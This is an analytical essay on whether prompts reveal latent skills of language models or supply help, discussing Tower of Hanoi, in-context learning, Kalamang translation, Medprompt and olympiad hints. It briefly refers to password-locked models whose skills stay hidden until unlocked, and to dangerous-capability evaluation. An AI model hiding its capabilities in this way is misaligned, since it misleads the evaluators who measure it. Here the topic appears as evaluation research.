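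In response, Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the impossible River Crossing cases and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They noted that the models had already failed at a version of River Crossing that takes only 11 moves. Their best evidence comes from the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, where the first wrong move usually came after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, the whole answer would take about 2,550 tokens, well under the limit of 64,000. A shortage of space therefore can't explain the error, and neither can a decision to stop early, because the models made an illegal move.

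Small errors could explain the collapse, because they accumulate. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting T tokens right is pᵀ. With p = 0.9999 and 10,000 tokens, that chance is about 37%. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an even simpler rule, which determines the disk to move from the move's number in binary. It found the same collapse on long sequences and attributed it to an accumulation of small random errors.

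But a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results. One mistake every 40 or 50 moves would spoil about half of all attempts at the five-disk puzzle, and at least one model solved it nearly every time. The error rate must rise as the puzzle grows, perhaps because there are more disks to keep track of.

All these experiments used models that were available by January 2026, so the sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to current ones. The comparison between prompts is still useful. Writing a well-known program may be mere recall, but Lawsen's models recalled the very method that Apple's prompt supplied. The prompt gave them something they already had, which would explain why it didn't help. What they lacked was the ability to carry out hundreds of steps without a slip, and the explanation couldn't provide that. (A model that can run its own program doesn't need this ability. Shojaee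 and colleagues ruled out such tools because they wanted to test the model's own reasoning.)

### Supplying the earlier steps of a task

Many tasks have several steps, and a mistake in an early one can spoil the rest. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, tested this with models that take images and video as well as text. They divided ten tasks into 46 smaller ones and recorded which steps depend on which. For each step, they measured a model's accuracy in three conditions:

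- *Natural capability* is its accuracy when the prompt says nothing about the earlier steps.
- *Intrinsic capability* is its accuracy when the prompt gives the correct answers to them.
- *Resilience capability* is its accuracy when the prompt gives wrong answers to them.

If correct answers to the earlier steps raise accuracy a great deal, then the model was mostly failing before it reached the step in question. If accuracy stays low, the model has trouble with the step itself. The averages for 12 models, leaving out steps that have no earlier ones, were:

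| Kind of step | Earlier answers absent | Earlier answers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 |

Without help, the models seemed to be worst at cognitive steps, which involve reasoning about what they have perceived. Supplying the earlier answers removed 54% of the errors on cognitive steps, which became the second worst category, but about three-quarters of the spatial and temporal errors remained. On average, supplying only the most helpful earlier answer produced 84% of the gain from supplying them all, and that answer was rarely the one that was hardest for the models.

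"Intrinsic capability" is too strong a name for a score that depends on help from the prompt. If the task is to add up the dice in a photograph and the prompt lists the number on each die, the model only has to add, so the score measures only its addition. Natural capability is the better measure of whether the model can do the whole task.

The wrong answers lowered accuracy on perception and spatial steps for all 12 models, but raised it on cognitive steps for 10 of them. This gain may come from the question included with each wrong answer, which indicates how to break the problem down. Part of the gain from correct answers could therefore also come from the questions. The comparison isn't exact, because Hu and colleagues sometimes marked the correct answers on the image but gave the wrong ones only as text.

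### When a prompt fails on new problems

A prompt may fail on held-out problems because it fits the problems used to find it too closely. The model may still have the skill, and a better prompt could bring it out.

Lumer and colleagues' experiments support this objection. In one comparison, they ran GEPA on the same model and questions with two kinds of feedback. When the feedback named the particular fault, such as a source that didn't support a claim, the resulting prompts raised the score on new topics by an average of 0.075, whereas prompts produced with only a numerical score as feedback lowered it by 0.021. There were only two runs of each kind, but someone who had tried only numerical feedback might have concluded that a prompt couldn't improve how the model cited sources.

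Giummarra and colleagues found a similar failure with SkillOpt, another optimizer, which edits a document of advice placed before each problem. SkillOpt raised Qwen's HotpotQA score from 0.62 to 0.78 on the problems used for selection, but lowered it by about 3 points on held-out problems. The same model did better with a one-line prompt, so the failure came from the advice.

The held-out test therefore tests the prompt, and a failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. If every prompt still fails after repeated searches from different starting points, with more training problems and more detailed feedback, it is more likely that the skill is missing. Even then, the failures don't prove it, because an ordinary search was unlikely to find the sentence that unlocked the password-locked models.

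## Prompts with hundreds of examples: where prompting meets training

A solved example in a prompt can also be used as training data. Someone with 1,000 customer questions, each labelled with its topic, can put them all in a model's prompt or use them to adjust the model's weights. If the model labels new questions correctly after its weights are adjusted, most people would say that training taught it the task. It isn't obvious why the same success with the examples in the prompt should count as revealing a skill the model already had.

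The issue hardly arose when prompts had to be short. The original Llama 2, from 2023, could process about 4,000 tokens at a time, enough for perhaps 150 short questions with labels. Google's Gemini 1.5, from 2024, could process a million tokens, enough for more than 36,000 such questions.

### Recognising a task and learning one

A few English sentences with Spanish translations are enough to make a language model translate from English to Spanish, as *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) points out, although they don't come close to specifying how to translate. This is called task recognition, because the model learned Spanish in training and the examples only show which task the user wants. In task learning, by contrast, the model uses the examples to work out a relation between inputs and outputs that it didn't already know.

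Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, give testable definitions of task recognition and task learning. Under pure recognition, the model's answer depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired. Shuffling the labels should therefore not harm recognition, but it should ruin task learning.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) make a theoretical case for recognition in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They assume that a model's training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, and prove that examples in a prompt can then efficiently pick out one of these tasks, much as coin flips did in the Bayesian account of prompting. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

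### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

The classic experiments, from 2022 and 2023, used models that are now out of date, but tampering with the labels is still a useful method.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested 12 models, the largest being GPT-3, usually with 16 solved examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. In three of four further comparisons, examples whose labels were always wrong kept at least 92% of the benefit of correctly labelled ones. Replacing the example questions with unrelated text lowered scores by another 3 to 16 points for most of the models tested. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what the questions and the possible answers looked like.

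A year later, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, flipped the labels, so the prompt called every positive film review negative and every negative one positive. They still marked answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with flipped ones. Flipping the labels had little effect on small models.

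*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that larger models are more sensitive to noise in the prompt. This sensitivity might explain part of the drop, but confusion alone would push accuracy on a two-way choice towards 50%. Because text-davinci-002 got as low as 22.5%, it must have been following the flipped labels.

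Pan and colleagues measured the two effects separately on 16 sets of classification questions. They used random labels to measure recognition. To measure learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1, which they reassigned for every question. Even the smallest models beat chance with random labels, but scores rose with larger models and more examples only when the labels were arbitrary symbols. Given only 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-weight model from Meta did about as well with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary labels.

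But the models learn little in these experiments. A model that can already tell a positive review from a negative one needs only 1 bit of information to learn that "positive" is now called 0, or that it should give the opposite of its usual answer. Its ability to judge a review comes from its weights. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of recognition.

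Wei and colleagues also ran a test where word meanings were no help. The examples were lists of numbers that a linear rule sorted into two groups, and the largest models could learn to sort new lists. This is better evidence of task learning, since knowing the names of the groups would not be enough. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also found that models could learn truly new tasks from a prompt, but struggled to overcome all the preferences they had acquired in training.

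A single model can therefore do both recognition and learning. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

### From ten examples to thousands

The best-known work on very long prompts is *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues. According to *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025), it showed that performance keeps improving as the number of examples grows into the thousands. Performance improved on tasks with and without natural language, although the main results came from a single model.

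Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found the same with several smaller models. One of their tasks, Banking-77, is to decide which of 77 problems a bank customer is describing, such as a failed top-up or a stolen card. For a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had adapted to read 80,000 tokens, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five tasks, and by 50.8 points on one of them.

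They also trained the model's weights on the same examples. With a fairly small number of examples, prompting generally did better than LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights. On a task with 151 categories, neither LoRA nor training all the weights ever beat a prompt with the same number of examples. On most of the other tasks, training all the weights eventually did better than prompting, but it needed far more examples than would fit in the prompt. So for a few hundred or a thousand examples, it made surprisingly little difference whether they were put in the prompt or used to train the weights.

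Some of the improvement probably comes from covering more of the 77 banking problems. Ten examples can illustrate at most 10 of them, so the model has to guess what the bank means by the other 67. A thousand examples can illustrate each problem about 13 times.

Bertsch and colleagues suspect that the model then looks up similar examples instead of working out a general rule. Choosing examples that resembled each question raised accuracy on Banking-77 by 51.5 points when the prompt contained one example, but by only 4.9 when it contained 1,500, presumably because a random selection that large already includes similar ones. In another test, they prevented distant examples from influencing one another's internal vectors, but let the new question draw on all of them. The model did nearly as well, which it couldn't have done if it first needed to combine all the examples into a rule.

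If they are right, a prompt with 1,500 examples works rather like the table in Hsu and Lai's random network, which averaged the values at nearby points. But a language model has to treat "my card has vanished" and "someone took my wallet" as similar problems. An untrained network can't do that, so the ability to tell which questions are alike must come from training.

Looking up a similar example also seems to be easier than using all the examples together. *AdapShot* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues in which models handled 64,000 tokens when similar examples were enough, but some models' performance fell at 16,000 tokens when the task required every example.

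Stronger models don't always gain much from long prompts. On the 151-category task, Bertsch and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 levelled off early, and that part of their gain came from no longer inventing categories. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 examples improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by only about 4.7% and o3-mini's by 1.8%. A model with extra training in using long lists of examples gained more than 15%.

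### Worked solutions and problems without solutions

In mathematics, two problems can look alike but need different methods, so a similar example may mislead the model. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 problems with worked solutions. Choosing the problems most similar to the one being asked helped on Banking-77 but hurt on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories.

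Reasoning models nevertheless improved when the prompt contained more worked solutions. Qwen3-14B's accuracy in geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128, and it wrote 24% less reasoning of its own. Other models' results were erratic and often got worse. Chung and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models were learning from the prompt and not just matching patterns.

The methods may not have been new to the models, though. Qwen3's training data must have included a great deal of school geometry, and the solutions may have helped it select methods it had already learned. Chung and colleagues discuss a finding that supports this. Weaker models did best with solutions they had written themselves, which can't contain methods those models were unable to produce.

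Agarwal's team also tried putting model-written solutions into the prompt in place of human ones. If someone uses an answer key to discard the wrong solutions, the prompt contains a little information from the key, but only about the example problems.

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) reports that a list of problems without answers or worked solutions could improve performance substantially. Such a list can show what kind of problem is coming and how hard it will be, but the model has to get the method for solving it from its weights, so the improvement is what we would expect from elicitation.

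Comparing prompts that list unsolved problems with prompts that also give the solutions isn't quite conclusive. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* suggests that a model might work out an unfamiliar task from the problems alone if its training left few possibilities for what the task could be. The comparison is still informative and easy to run. Suppose a model solves 40% of new problems with no examples, 55% after a list of unsolved problems and 60% after the same problems with solutions. Three-quarters of the 20-point gain then didn't depend on having solutions in the prompt.

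### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Success is harder to attribute to training when the task involves a language the model has hardly seen, such as Kalamang, which has virtually no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) asked language models to translate between Kalamang and English using a grammar. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials as the grammar, a word list and 375 sentences with translations.

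Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 made the test famous by comparing the model with a person who had learned from the same materials. That person wasn't fluent in Kalamang but rated both the model's translations and their own. Aycock, Stap and colleagues regard this as a possible source of bias in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024).

Aycock and colleagues also took the book apart. About a fifth of it consists of sentences, phrases and words with translations, and the rest explains the grammar. They put different parts into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on 100 sentences. The scores below measure how well the characters and words of a translation match a correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100:

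| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's translated sentences, word list and 400 more sentences | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The translated examples were about as useful as the whole book for translating into English, and provided about 85% of the book's benefit for translating into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues conclude that the model learned mainly from the book's examples and made no effective use of its explanations.

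The explanations alone provided half of the whole book's benefit in one direction and two-thirds in the other, but they probably helped because they mention Kalamang words. Across all the prompts, the score depended closely on how many of the words in the test sentences appeared somewhere in the prompt. The word list is about a ninth as long as the explanations, and it did better in both directions.

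So the Kalamang vocabulary came from the prompt. To estimate what the model contributed, we can ask how well someone could do with the same materials and no model, as Aaronson did with the waterfall. Aycock and colleagues ran a simple program that replaced each word with its nearest match in the dictionary. It scored 18.9 when translating into Kalamang and 18.2 into English, about ten points less than Gemini with the word list. Those ten points roughly measure what Gemini added, such as its knowledge of English and of how translations usually work. A better program might have narrowed the gap.

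Aycock and colleagues also trained a small translation model on the book's sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 into English, about 6 points less than Gemini. Nobody would say that the small model could already translate Kalamang before this training, and it would be odd to say so of Gemini just because the sentences went into its prompt instead.

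Adding a summary of Kalamang's main features, such as its word order, to the examples helped slightly on tasks that directly test grammar. Aycock and colleagues therefore don't claim that language models can't learn from explanations in general. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old model, and newer ones may get much more out of a grammar.

### Does a prompt act like a change to the weights?

Some researchers have argued that prompting and training are more alike than they seem, because a model that reads examples behaves as if its weights had changed. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple version of this argument.

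In a transformer, each attention layer passes its output to a small network, which starts by multiplying that output by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the attention output at some position when the model reads only the question, and a′ the output at the same position when examples come first. Dherin and colleagues show that:

W a′ = (W + ΔW) a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Suppose, using single numbers in place of vectors, that the weight is 3 and the examples change the attention output from 2 to 4. The product changes from 6 to 12. Without the examples, raising the weight from 3 to 6 would also give 12. For this question, then, adding the examples has the same effect as a certain change to the weights. Dherin and colleagues calculated the equivalent weight changes for every layer of a ten-layer transformer and got the same outputs to within about a millionth. Innocenti and Achour (2025),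 in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to more realistic transformer blocks and tested it on simple regression tasks.

The equation doesn't show that the model has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that it holds for any prompt, with or without examples, and even for untrained weights. "Output 57" is equivalent to a change in the weights too. The equivalent change also differs from one question to the next, so in general no single new set of weights can replace the prompt exactly. (For a one-layer transformer, they found a fixed change that was a good approximation on new questions.)

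They also describe the changes as a form of gradient descent, the standard training method, in which each step adjusts the weights to reduce the error. But they point out that any series of additions to the weights can be written this way.

The link to training is closer under stronger assumptions. Building on work by von Oswald and colleagues (2023), Dherin and colleagues set the weights of a network by hand, using a simplified form of attention called linear attention. Reading pairs of inputs and outputs has exactly the same effect on this network as one step of gradient descent on those pairs. They also trained small transformers with ordinary attention to fit linear functions. In these, the equivalent weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes that real training made.

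The comparison with gradient descent doesn't fit large language models well. One step of gradient descent on a whole set of examples adds up their effects, so their order can't matter. But Bertsch and colleagues found that grouping the examples by category lowered accuracy by 25.7 points in a prompt with 1,169 examples. Chung and colleagues found that the order of worked solutions mattered more as their number grew. Kossen and colleagues also deny that in-context learning is conventional learning, partly because models don't give equal weight to all the information in the prompt.

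Even if prompting matched gradient descent perfectly, we wouldn't know whether a prompt had taught the model a skill, because training can also bring out a skill that is already there. For example, a little training unlocked the password-locked models.

### "Is In-Context Learning Learning?"

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on nine tasks built from artificial symbols, to keep them from relying on what they knew about language. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a string of digits contains an even number of zeros or whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. The prompts contained up to 100 examples.

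On average, accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 examples. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words but left the examples intact, the models did badly with few examples but nearly caught up as more were added. By then, almost all of their accuracy came from the examples. This is the reverse of what Min and colleagues found, probably because the tasks differ. A model can judge a film review without examples, but it needs them to judge a string of symbols when nobody has stated the rule.

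The models were less accurate when the test questions differed systematically from the examples, especially if the prompt asked for written-out reasoning. Their accuracy also varied between similar tasks. Their best average was 94% on finding a pattern in a string, but 61% on recognising a reversed string. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not a robust kind.

That conclusion depends on a demanding definition of learning, which requires a learner to do well on new questions even if they come from a different source than the examples. The usual definition in learning theory requires success only on new questions from the same source. Ordinary machine-learning programs, such as decision trees, also got worse on questions from a different source in all but one of the tasks where de Wynter tried them, and few people would deny that those programs learn.

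### Where prompting becomes teaching

The number of examples above which success should count as teaching, rather than as the model's own skill, depends on the task. Thirty-two examples, 16 for each label, were enough to get text-davinci-002 to reverse most of its answers, while a model already competent in banking might need several hundred to identify which name a particular bank uses for each of 77 problems.

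The shape of the learning curve is more informative. If accuracy jumps after a few examples and then stays flat, the examples have probably done little more than identify the task. In Min and colleagues' experiments, accuracy hardly rose after eight examples. A curve that keeps rising after hundreds of examples suggests the model is getting something new from each one.

A curve of accuracy against the number of examples can also mislead. On one of de Wynter's maze tasks, accuracy rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so a score of 9% means the models mostly failed to answer in the required form. The first part of the rise came from getting the format right, and only the part above 50% could reflect learning about mazes.

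An evaluator could deal with this by drawing a second curve from the same examples with their answers shuffled. Format and recognition would raise both curves, so the gap between them would show how much the correct pairing of questions and answers contributes. The evaluator could also compare the model with a simple program that copies the answer of the most similar example. De Wynter included programs of this kind, and they beat the models' average performance with prompts on half of the tasks where they were tried.

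Neither check settles whether to credit the model or the prompt for a skill learned from the prompt, because learning from examples is itself a skill. Someone who learns a card game from its rulebook in one evening couldn't play it that morning, but they could already learn card games. Similarly, Gemini 1.5 Flash couldn't translate Kalamang, but it could learn to do so crudely from a word list and some translated sentences.

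This ability to learn comes from training, and it varies between models, as *MachineLearningLM* found. It can also have a drawback. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared models trained on simple operations on binary numbers, with different numbers of examples in their training prompts. The test then gave every model the same 128 examples. The more examples a model's training prompts had contained, the more its error depended on whether the test examples were right or misleading.

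It is therefore best for evaluators to report a skill together with the examples it requires. If a model can carry out a dangerous procedure only after reading 500 expert demonstrations, the risk depends largely on who can obtain them. But a model that needs only a list of 500 problems anyone could write already has the dangerous knowledge in its weights.

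## Large benchmark gains from prompting: skill revealed or help given

Five hundred expert demonstrations obviously count as help, but many of the best-known gains from prompting came from much less text, sometimes a single sentence. Researchers who reported these gains usually concluded that the model already had the skill. To judge whether they were right, we need to know what the prompt contained, whether its writer knew the answers, and how the model performed without it.

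### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, put the sentence "Let's think step by step" at the start of a model's answer and let the model write out its reasoning. They then added a closing phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number that followed. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, this raised the score on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. It also raised the score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, a gain of about 400 of the 1,319 problems.

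The sentence is about six tokens long, so it can hold only a quarter of a bit of information per extra correct answer on GSM8K. Because it holds so little and contains no arithmetic, it can't have supplied the answers or a method for finding them.

Kojima and colleagues also tried 15 other sentences on MultiArith. These are some of the results:

| Start of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 17.7% |
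| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5% |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |
| "It's a beautiful day." | 13.1% |

The model scored at least 45.7% with each of the nine sentences that encouraged reasoning, and no more than 18.8% with any of the seven misleading or irrelevant ones. So extra text alone doesn't help, and Kojima and colleagues didn't get their result by picking one lucky wording out of 16.

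Eight problems with worked solutions raised the MultiArith score further, to 93.0%. The sentence alone produced about 80% of the gain that worked solutions did, without showing the model how to solve anything. The sentence improved small models' scores little. Since every model was given the same sentence, the larger models' gains must have depended on something in their weights.

Some of the other gains had little to do with reasoning. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The sentence seemed to raise the score on it from 12.7% to 54.8%, but when Kojima and colleagues changed the closing phrase to "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the sentence and 52.3% with it. The apparent gain of 42 points came entirely from getting the model to answer in the required form. On a puzzle about flipping coins, the same change cut the gain from 79 points to 34.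 The arithmetic gains hardly changed, so they are much better evidence of a latent skill.

### One sentence and a 500-page document

In 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 could read 200,000 tokens (about 500 pages) at once, but it often failed to answer questions that depended on a single sentence within that text. Willison (2023) reports that Anthropic raised the model's score on a test of this from 27% to 98% by starting its reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:".

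If a 500-page document has about 10,000 sentences, identifying one of them takes about 13 bits of information. The added words are the same for every question, so they supply none of those bits, and Claude 2.1 must have found the right sentence itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs* describes the problem as a reluctance to answer from a single sentence, especially one that seems out of place. If that is right, the added words worked rather like a jailbreak, by changing what the model would do with a sentence it could already find.

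The added words do imply that a relevant sentence exists. This helps in a test where one does, but a user's document may not contain the answer. A model whose reply already begins "Here is the most relevant sentence" is then more likely to quote something anyway. Anyone using this trick should also test it on documents without the answer.

### Prompting as behavioural science

Holtzman and Tan argue that finding such prompts is a kind of behavioural science. Researchers change a model's prompt, observe how it responds and look for patterns. They can do this without knowing how the model works internally, much as plant breeders learned to produce the crops they wanted long before anyone understood genes.

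In one of their examples, researchers explored an early version of GPT-4 through prompts and reported many surprising abilities. Others then used prompts to find where some of those abilities stopped. GPT-4 could decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but it had trouble encoding the same cipher. It also did much worse when the shift wasn't 1, 3 or 13, the values people commonly use online. Finding this pattern took more than one prompt. A model that had learned the general rule should handle a shift of 8 as easily as a shift of 13, so the pattern suggests that the skill came from particular examples in its training text.

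Holtzman and Tan are less convincing in their reply to the charge of "prompt hacking", or trying different wordings until the score looks good. They say evaluating a model in isolation is a category error, because only a model with a prompt and a way of picking tokens can answer anything. They count a better result from a better prompt as a capability of the whole system, just as we measure a program's speed on particular hardware. This reasoning suits a product with a fixed prompt, but it doesn't tell us how much the model itself supplied.

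They also point out that step-by-step reasoning has worked for many families of large models, so the first success was probably not a quirk of one model's training.

### Taking Medprompt apart

Other large gains come from combining several techniques. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed Medprompt, a procedure for GPT-4, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* They tested it on MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples in its prompt and 90.2% with Medprompt. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained specially for medicine, scored 86.5%.

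For each exam question, Medprompt does the following:

1. It finds the five most similar questions in a separate training set.
2. It puts them in the prompt with their answers and with explanations that GPT-4 wrote beforehand. The program has already discarded any explanation that led to a wrong answer.
3. It asks GPT-4 the exam question five times, shuffling the four options each time, and takes the most common answer.

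Nori and colleagues added the techniques one at a time. The written-out reasoning raised the score by 3.4 points, and the solved examples and the voting raised it by 2.2 points each. These figures are approximate because each depends on the order in which the researchers added the techniques.

The reasoning in the examples seems to have served mainly as a cue. In a separate comparison with five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own explanations in the examples and 83.8% with explanations by clinicians. If the explanations had helped by teaching medicine, the clinicians' versions should have done at least as well.

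Voting adds no medical information either. If a model picks the right one of two options 60% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts is right 68% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting strengthens whatever tendency the model already has, and uses five times as much computing.

The solved examples are harder to classify. Medprompt uses a different prompt for each question, so a prompt could supply the answer to its particular question. The program that chooses the examples has no access to the exam answer, so it can't pick examples because they contain it. But a similar training question might happen to mention the fact that the exam question requires.

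To check that they hadn't fitted Medprompt to the test questions, Nori and colleagues set aside 20% of each dataset until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest. This is good evidence against overfitting, but facts in the examples could still have helped, because Medprompt could retrieve examples containing useful facts for the held-out questions too. By Nori and colleagues' figures, the examples contributed only about a quarter of the total gain, so facts in them could explain no more than that.

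On eight exams in other fields, such as law, accounting and nursing, the same procedure raised GPT-4's average score by 7.3 points over a prompt without examples, compared with 7.1 points on the medical tests. Most of what Medprompt contributed was therefore not medical knowledge.

### Models that reason without being asked

A year later, much of Medprompt was unnecessary. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found in *From Medprompt to o1* that o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt. It also scored 98.2% on Japan's 2024 medical licensing exam, held after its training data ended, while an older GPT-4 model with Medprompt scored 92.7%.

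Putting five solved examples in the prompt lowered o1-preview's MedQA score. A more detailed task description helped slightly, and voting still helped on every test. The model also did better when the prompt told it to reason for longer.

This fits the view that the request for reasoning had been a cue, because it became unnecessary once training made reasoning the default. It doesn't prove that the older GPT-4 could have reached 96% with a better prompt, since o1-preview was a different model with more training. The result also complicates the search for latent skills, because a prompt that brings out a skill in one model may partly hide it in the next.

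Wording still matters for later models, though the effect is uneven. GEPA's rewritten prompts no longer helped two models from 2026 on HotpotQA, but a few irrelevant remarks severely lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics. Careful prompting may now improve scores less than it once did, but a capable model can still look incompetent because of a bad prompt. Holtzman and Tan cite the first of the Prompting Science Reports by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), whose title calls prompt engineering "complicated and contingent".

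### Two hints at the Mathematical Olympiad

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) at first worded prompts to suit particular problems, which nobody did in the cases so far. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems that require full proofs. They told the model to use mathematical induction for Problem 1 and, for Problem 2, analytic geometry, which means giving the points coordinates and calculating.

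The rest of their procedure was the same for every problem. The model wrote a solution and tried to improve it. The same model then received instructions to act as a strict examiner and list every error or gap, and it revised the solution in response. The checking and revision repeated until the solution passed five checks in a row or the program stopped without an accepted solution.

With this procedure, Gemini solved five of the six problems. It had scored only 31.6% when MathArena, an independent group, gave it 32 attempts at each problem and let it choose the best.

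Clever Hans's questioners knew the answers, but the examiner is the same model that attempted the proof, and it is given only the problem and that attempt. It checks every solution, right or wrong, so a request to revise doesn't reveal that a person has spotted a mistake.

Part of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request, and it nearly always used them all on the first attempt. MathArena's 32 attempts each started afresh, while Huang and Yang's procedure let the model continue from what it had already written. One could separate the effect of the instructions from that of the extra reasoning by giving the model the same number of further requests that say only "continue".

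The hints are different because people chose them after reading the problems. Huang and Yang argued that the hints were too general to give insight into any particular problem and only reduced the search. The obvious objection is that choosing a method is part of solving an olympiad problem, and a contestant would be disqualified for getting a hint like "induction" from a coach.

Huang and Yang later tested whether Gemini needed the hints by removing them and changing nothing else. Gemini still solved both problems correctly, but it used more computation. Two other models, Grok-4 and GPT-5, solved the same five problems without hints. Gemini's unaided solution to Problem 1 starts by working out the smallest case, as an induction would.

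The later runs support their claim that the hints saved effort rather than adding a new ability. The earlier successes on Problems 1 and 2 all came with hints, so they showed only that Gemini could solve those problems once someone had picked the method.

MathArena also tested the published code with Gemini on a university competition held after the code's release, so Huang and Yang couldn't have adapted their instructions to the problems. Gemini scored 94.5% with the code, which would have ranked third among 434 human participants, and 57.7% without it, which would have ranked 92nd.

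### The value of a four-bit hint

The two hints contain very little information. Suppose a solver has 16 methods to choose from: induction, contradiction, the pigeonhole principle, invariants, extreme cases, double counting, colouring, generating functions, modular arithmetic, infinite descent, standard inequalities, coordinates, complex numbers, inversion, angle chasing and trigonometry. If all are equally likely, naming one gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the two hints give 8 bits in total.

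Even that figure is probably too high, because Problem 1 asks about every whole number n from 3 upwards, which already suggests induction. If the solver would have given the right method a one-in-four chance without the hint, the hint adds only 2 bits.

But a few bits can save a lot of work. Suppose that only one of the 16 methods works and the solver picks one at random on each run. Naming the right method then cuts the average number of runs by a factor of 16. A solver that never repeats a failed method would still need 8.5 tries on average, if the right method always succeeds.

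The difference grows with the number of choices, because each choice from a list of 16 takes only 4 more bits to state but multiplies the number of possible combinations by 16. Five such choices take 20 bits to state and have 16⁵ combinations, or about a million. If the solver can't tell whether it is on the right track until the end, those 20 bits may determine whether it finds a proof in an hour or never finds it. If it can check each choice as it goes, it needs at most 80 tries.

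So it matters both whether Gemini succeeded without the hints and how much computing it needed. Human contestants get four and a half hours for three problems, so a hint that saves several hours might decide whether they solve a problem, even if they would have solved it eventually.

### How much help an evaluator should allow

An evaluator who gave Gemini one attempt per problem would have badly underestimated it, while one who added a hint to each problem might have given it too much credit. One reasonable rule is to allow anything that is the same for every problem, including repeated attempts and instructions to check the work, and to report separately any results that needed help from someone who had read the problem. Under this rule, Huang and Yang's examiner would be allowed, but results obtained by adding the word "induction" to the prompt would be reported separately.

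The rule isn't enough for dangerous skills, because the people who misuse a model can also give it hints. A trained chemist could read a failed answer, notice that the model chose the wrong type of reaction and suggest another. If such a person is a realistic threat, the test should include someone with similar training who gives that kind of help. The evaluator should then compare the result with what that person can do without the model.

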